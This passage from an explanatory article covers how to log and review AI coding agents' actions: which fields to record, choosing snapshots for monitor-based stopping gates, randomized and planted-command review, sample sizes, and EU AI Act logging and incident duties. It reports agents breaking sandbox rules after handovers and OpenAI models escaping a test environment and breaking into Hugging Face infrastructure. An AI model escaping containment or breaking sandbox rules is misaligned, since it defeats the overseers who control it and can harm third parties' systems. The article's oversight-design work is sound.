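| Time of each harmful event | Telling whether a stop would have come too late |
| The exact prompt the reviewer saw, and how long they looked at it | Blind re-review, and spotting approvals by reflex |
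| A code for the reviewer, and the number of prompts already seen that day | Comparing strict and lenient reviewers, and measuring fatigue |
| The reason for intervening | Turning a hidden confounder into a recorded one |
| The probability of review, and whether review took place | Reweighting |
| Model, server and tool versions, and random seeds | Checking that a rerun uses the same agent |

Some of this only requires a change of settings, as with the fields that Claude Code leaves out of its exported log by default.

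Engineers should record their reason for intervening before they know the outcome, and the form should ask whether they relied on anything outside the log, such as a colleague's warning about an outage. The company also needs reasons for a random sample of approvals, since otherwise it learns of such information only when it leads someone to refuse a command. If developers can turn approval prompts on and off, the log should include their reasons for doing so.

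A model's name isn't enough to identify the agent. When Zhao and colleagues repeated 40 test inputs with the same seeds on the same running server process, all 40 outputs matched. Across different server processes, 14 of the 40 differed.

Outcome labels also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues analyzed logs from an airline customer-service benchmark and found that the reported scores understated by nearly 50% how reliably agents could complete tasks.

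### Which states to save

Saving the environment before every action would let an investigator rerun an episode from any step, but most of those snapshots would never be useful. Suppose a company is considering retry gates with thresholds of 0.50 or higher, and a gate blocks any score above its threshold. One episode has these made-up scores:

| Step | Score | Thresholds that would first block here |
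|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | none |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.55 | none |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.81 | none |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.40 | none |

Three snapshots, taken just before steps 1, 3 and 5, are enough for every threshold in the range. These steps are the running maxima, meaning each scores higher than all earlier steps. Step 4 only ties with step 3, so any gate that would block step 4 would already have blocked step 3. The software can choose the snapshots as the episode runs, because identifying a new high requires only the scores so far.

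Zhao and colleagues prove that this is the smallest sufficient set if each rerun starts at the gate's first block. Fewer snapshots are needed if the only question is whether harm occurred. If step 2 did the damage, the snapshots before steps 3 and 5 can't change the answer. A new high at the last permitted step doesn't need a snapshot either, since the agent can't act after it. In their log of 7,200 episodes, 6,332 of the 16,456 snapshots would have been enough to estimate harm, which would have reduced storage from 441 to 173 GB.

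The result covers only gates that compare one known score with a threshold. An engineer may refuse a command with a low score, and a future monitor's scores will peak at different steps. Saving the state before irreversible actions and actions randomly selected for review is therefore also worthwhile.

If agents share a workspace, the company should also save the workspace whenever one agent hands over to another. Zhao and colleagues let one agent work for up to seven steps before a second continued in the same workspace. The second agent broke the sandbox's rules in 11.5% of live runs. The rate was about 12% in tests that started it from a saved handover state, and 17.8% in tests that started it in a clean workspace.

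### Reviewing some actions at random

In randomized review, chance decides whether a reviewer sees an action, with a probability that the operator sets and records. A company could send an engineer every high-scoring action and a random 5% of the rest. This creates overlap among low-scoring actions. It also rules out hidden confounding of the choice, because random selection doesn't depend on outages or other unrecorded conditions.

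High-scoring actions still have no unreviewed group for comparison. The company can withhold review from some of them at random, but only if it can fully undo the action or the action runs in a sandbox. In a sandbox, it can also ask the engineer for a decision and then run the command in a disposable copy regardless of the answer, which shows what a refused command would have done.

A few details determine whether the data will be usable:

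- The software should draw once per episode, because weights multiply when it draws at every step.
- Restarting a task shouldn't give the developer a new draw.
- The log needs the probability for unreviewed episodes too.
- The analyst should compare episodes by the result of the draw, even if an engineer ignored the prompt. Comparing them by who actually looked would bring back the differences between careful and hurried engineers.

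Reviewing a random 5% measures how well engineers review at roughly their current workload. Reviewers who see more prompts may catch less, so to find out what happens when they review everything, the company would have to randomly assign whole teams or weeks to full review.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Let p₀ be the failure rate without review and p₁ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

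n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

episodes.

| Failure rate without review | With review | Episodes per group | Expected failures in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | about 765 | 31 |
| 3% | 2.67% | about 40,000 | about 2,300 |
| 0.03% | 0.01% | about 78,000 | 31 |

The second row covers the case where review prevents only 11% of failures, the prevention rate calculated earlier from the testers' average catch rate. A company that plans for a large effect and runs 765 episodes per group would probably fail to detect an effect this small.

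The reviewed and unreviewed groups don't have to be the same size. With 5% random review, about 450 reviewed episodes out of 9,000 would be enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one, because the unreviewed group is large enough to estimate its failure rate precisely. Distinguishing the rates in the last row would take about 45,000 reviewed episodes out of 900,000.

The first and last rows need the same number of failures, about 23 without review and 8 with it, but rarer failures take longer to accumulate. At 10,000 episodes a month, two groups of 78,000 episodes would take almost 16 months to fill, and by then the company would probably have replaced the agent. A responsible company also wouldn't wait for 23 failures if each one meant losing a production database.

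For rare and severe failures, an operator therefore has to estimate each factor of the prevention rate separately. Logged times show whether a command would have reached a reviewer before it ran, planted tests can measure the catch rate, and reruns in a sandbox show what the agent does after a refusal. A randomized comparison can still measure the effect of review on a more common warning sign, such as commands that target production without permission, but review may not reduce damage by the same proportion.

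### Planted test actions

A planted test puts a harmful command in front of a reviewer during ordinary work and records the reviewer's response. Only the text of the prompt should change, as in Anthropic's experiment with testers. Airport security has long done something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags.

Planted harmful commands have to be rare to measure reviewers' ordinary attention, so results arrive slowly. Measuring a catch rate near 15% to within about five percentage points takes 200 plants, or 20,000 prompts if 1% of them are plants. More frequent plants give faster results, but reviewers may then catch more harmful commands because they see them more often. The measured catch rate would then hold only while the tests continue.

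Planted tests deceive people at work, so reviewers should know in advance that tests happen, though not when. The software should reveal each test as soon as the reviewer answers, then restore the real prompt. It seems fairest to report results for the group and not use them to discipline individuals, especially since the testers' results suggest that most people would fail. Punishment would also teach reviewers to refuse anything unusual, including useful work.

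Testing reviewers with planted commands can create a risk if a reviewer approves a dangerous-looking command because they assume it is a test. Refusing a planted command should therefore always be the correct response. The log also has to label planted commands clearly, or a later analyst may count them as real attempts by the agent.

### Storage, privacy and reviewers' time

Storage is probably the smallest cost of recording a coding agent in a sandbox. At the rate in Zhao and colleagues' log, the smaller set of snapshots would take about 240 GB for 10,000 episodes. But a company whose agent works on a database of several terabytes can't copy the database before every risky command, so it would need storage that saves only the changes.

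If a review takes a minute, 450 random reviews would take engineers less than eight hours, while 78,000 would take 1,300 hours. The smaller number is easy to justify if the company is about to hire people to review everything. Before committing to the larger one, the company should consider whether separating production from testing would make the question unnecessary.

Privacy is harder to deal with, because full context and snapshots can contain customers' data and passwords, and response times record how employees work. Zhao and colleagues found that a much smaller log was enough to judge a stopping gate. The log held only the monitor's scores, the harm and cost at each step, and the final outcome, but it gave the same certified upper limit on harm as the full record. A company could keep this smaller log for years and delete the rest after a few months, unless an incident occurs. But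 the smaller log isn't enough for reruns or blind re-review, so deleting the rest too early would make it impossible to estimate what a reviewer would have done.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, listed as in force on the legal database EUR-Lex, sets rules on logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers (the companies that supply the systems) and deployers (the organizations that use them) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

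None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing the wording of those four articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

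Many agents will fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples of high-risk uses, including credit scoring, safety components of critical infrastructure, and software that sorts job applications. An agent that writes code for an online shop probably doesn't count as high-risk, even if it can delete the shop's database.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date, and the later regulation didn't change that date. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so Article 73 probably has little effect before then. When the same company develops both the model and the system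 built on it, most of these reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead under the amended law.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

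A company could comply with all of this and still be unable to estimate whether review would have prevented a failure. Article 12 specifies minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, and those logs must identify who checked the results. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require logs to record the text a reviewer saw, the time they took, their reasons or the probability of review. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it doesn't require a catch rate. Incident reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often similar episodes ended well with or without review.

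Two provisions could help an investigator, though neither can recover a snapshot that was never saved. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data that the office needs to check the compliance of systems it supervises. By 2 September 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after their release, including a template. It could use that template to ask for the missing fields.
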